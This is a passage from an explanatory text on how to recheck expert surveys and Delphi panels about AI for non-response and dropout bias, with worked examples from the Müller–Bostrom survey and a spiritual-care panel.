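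Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from a conference on the philosophy of AI and 17 from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the most-cited group gave 50% dates that averaged 47 years earlier than those of the group's original respondents. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expect later dates, but said the sample was too small to be confident. The most-cited group's dates had a standard deviation of 110 years, so an average of two answers would typically be off by about 78 years through chance alone. The 25 who still did not reply may include the people who shared Dreyfus's view.

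Another gap in the same survey can be corrected without any assumption. When asked for the year by which such machines would be 90% likely, 28 respondents (16.5%) ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. Because "never" is later than any year, an analyst can rank these answers last. If the published median of 2075 leaves them out, the median for everyone is about the 60th percentile of the years named, which is probably later than 2075.

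Analysts learn more from a follow-up when the organisers choose few enough people to pay them well and pursue them persistently. Suppose 800 people were invited and only the 200 panellists in the example accepted. Without more answers, first-round agreement among all 800 could be between 17.5% and 92.5%. The organisers then pick 60 of the 600 non-respondents at random and offer each a large payment to answer the one item before seeing any feedback. If 45 answer and 27 of them (60%) agree, the estimate for everyone invited is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 60% = 62.5%. Allowing for the 15 who did not answer, the range is 51% to 70%. The follow-up has narrowed the range from 75 points to 19, though the small sample adds a chance error of five or six points.

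No large survey of AI researchers described here has done this. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents avoid the Expert Survey because of their opinions, though Katja Grace doubts the share is that high. If all of that 10% would have put the risk of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share of invited researchers giving at least 5% would fall from 57.8% to 53%. The median would still be 5%, but the poll is too small to establish the 10% figure used in this calculation.

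### Recomputing under several cutoffs

A reader who doubts the chosen consensus cutoff can apply several. The table shows the example's results under each cutoff, with the corrections for dropout.

| Treatment of the 48 leavers | Agreement | 70% cutoff | 75% cutoff | 80% cutoff | 85% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 85.5% | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Weighted by first answer | 80.0% | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
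| First answer carried forward | 75.5% | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| All counted as opposed | 65.0% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Varying both the cutoff and the treatment of panelists who dropped out shows that agreement on this item is reasonably secure at 70% and doubtful at 80%. Varying only the cutoff would make the item look firm, because the published figure passes every cutoff.

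Applied to a whole questionnaire, the method separates items that pass every common cutoff from those that pass or fail depending on which one the organisers choose, such as the 14 DELPHISTAR items that an 80% cutoff would have excluded. Estimates of risk can be even more sensitive to the cutoff. Saeri and colleagues report that, with pragmatic mitigations, all 24 AI risks keep at least a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2030. The number counted as serious falls from 24 at a 5% threshold to five at 10% and none at 15%.

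A reader who has the full distribution of answers can recompute agreement with a different cutoff, such as counting ratings of 6 to 9 instead of 7 to 9, but can't undo every choice the organisers made. For example, the reader can't work out what the same panel would have answered on a three-point scale.

### Checking a published panel

To check a panel's result, a reader needs to know how many people were invited, how many answered the first and last rounds, what share agreed in the last round, and what the cutoff was. Winiger and colleagues report all five figures for their panel on spiritual care. They invited 149 people; 102 answered the first round and 83 the second, which was the last. In that round, 87% agreed with the ban on AI performing sacraments or leading rituals (72 people if all 83 answered), above the 80% cutoff for strong agreement.

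1. Divide the number of finishers who agree by the number of people who answered the first round, then add all the leavers to the top line and divide again. If both results are on the same side of the cutoff, dropout did not decide the outcome. Here they are 71% (72 of 102) and 89% (91 of 102), so it could have.
2. Work out how many leavers would have had to agree for the item to pass. A cutoff of 80% requires 82 votes out of 102, so ten of the 19 leavers (53%) would have had to agree. The leavers would need to be far more opposed than the finishers to change the result.
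3. If the organisers give the first answers of leavers and stayers separately, weight by the inverse of the retention rates, then repeat the calculation with the leavers' first answers unchanged. The chaplains' panel saw this item only in the second round, so nobody can take this step.
4. Subtract the cutoff from the published share and divide by the proportion of invited people who did not finish. This is how much less likely to agree those people would have to be for the item to fail among everyone invited. Here it is 6.7 points divided by 0.44, or about 15 points. A follow-up sample, or a comparison of early and late answers, helps in judging whether a gap of that size is plausible.
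5. Move the cutoff five points in each direction. This item also passes at 75% and 85%.
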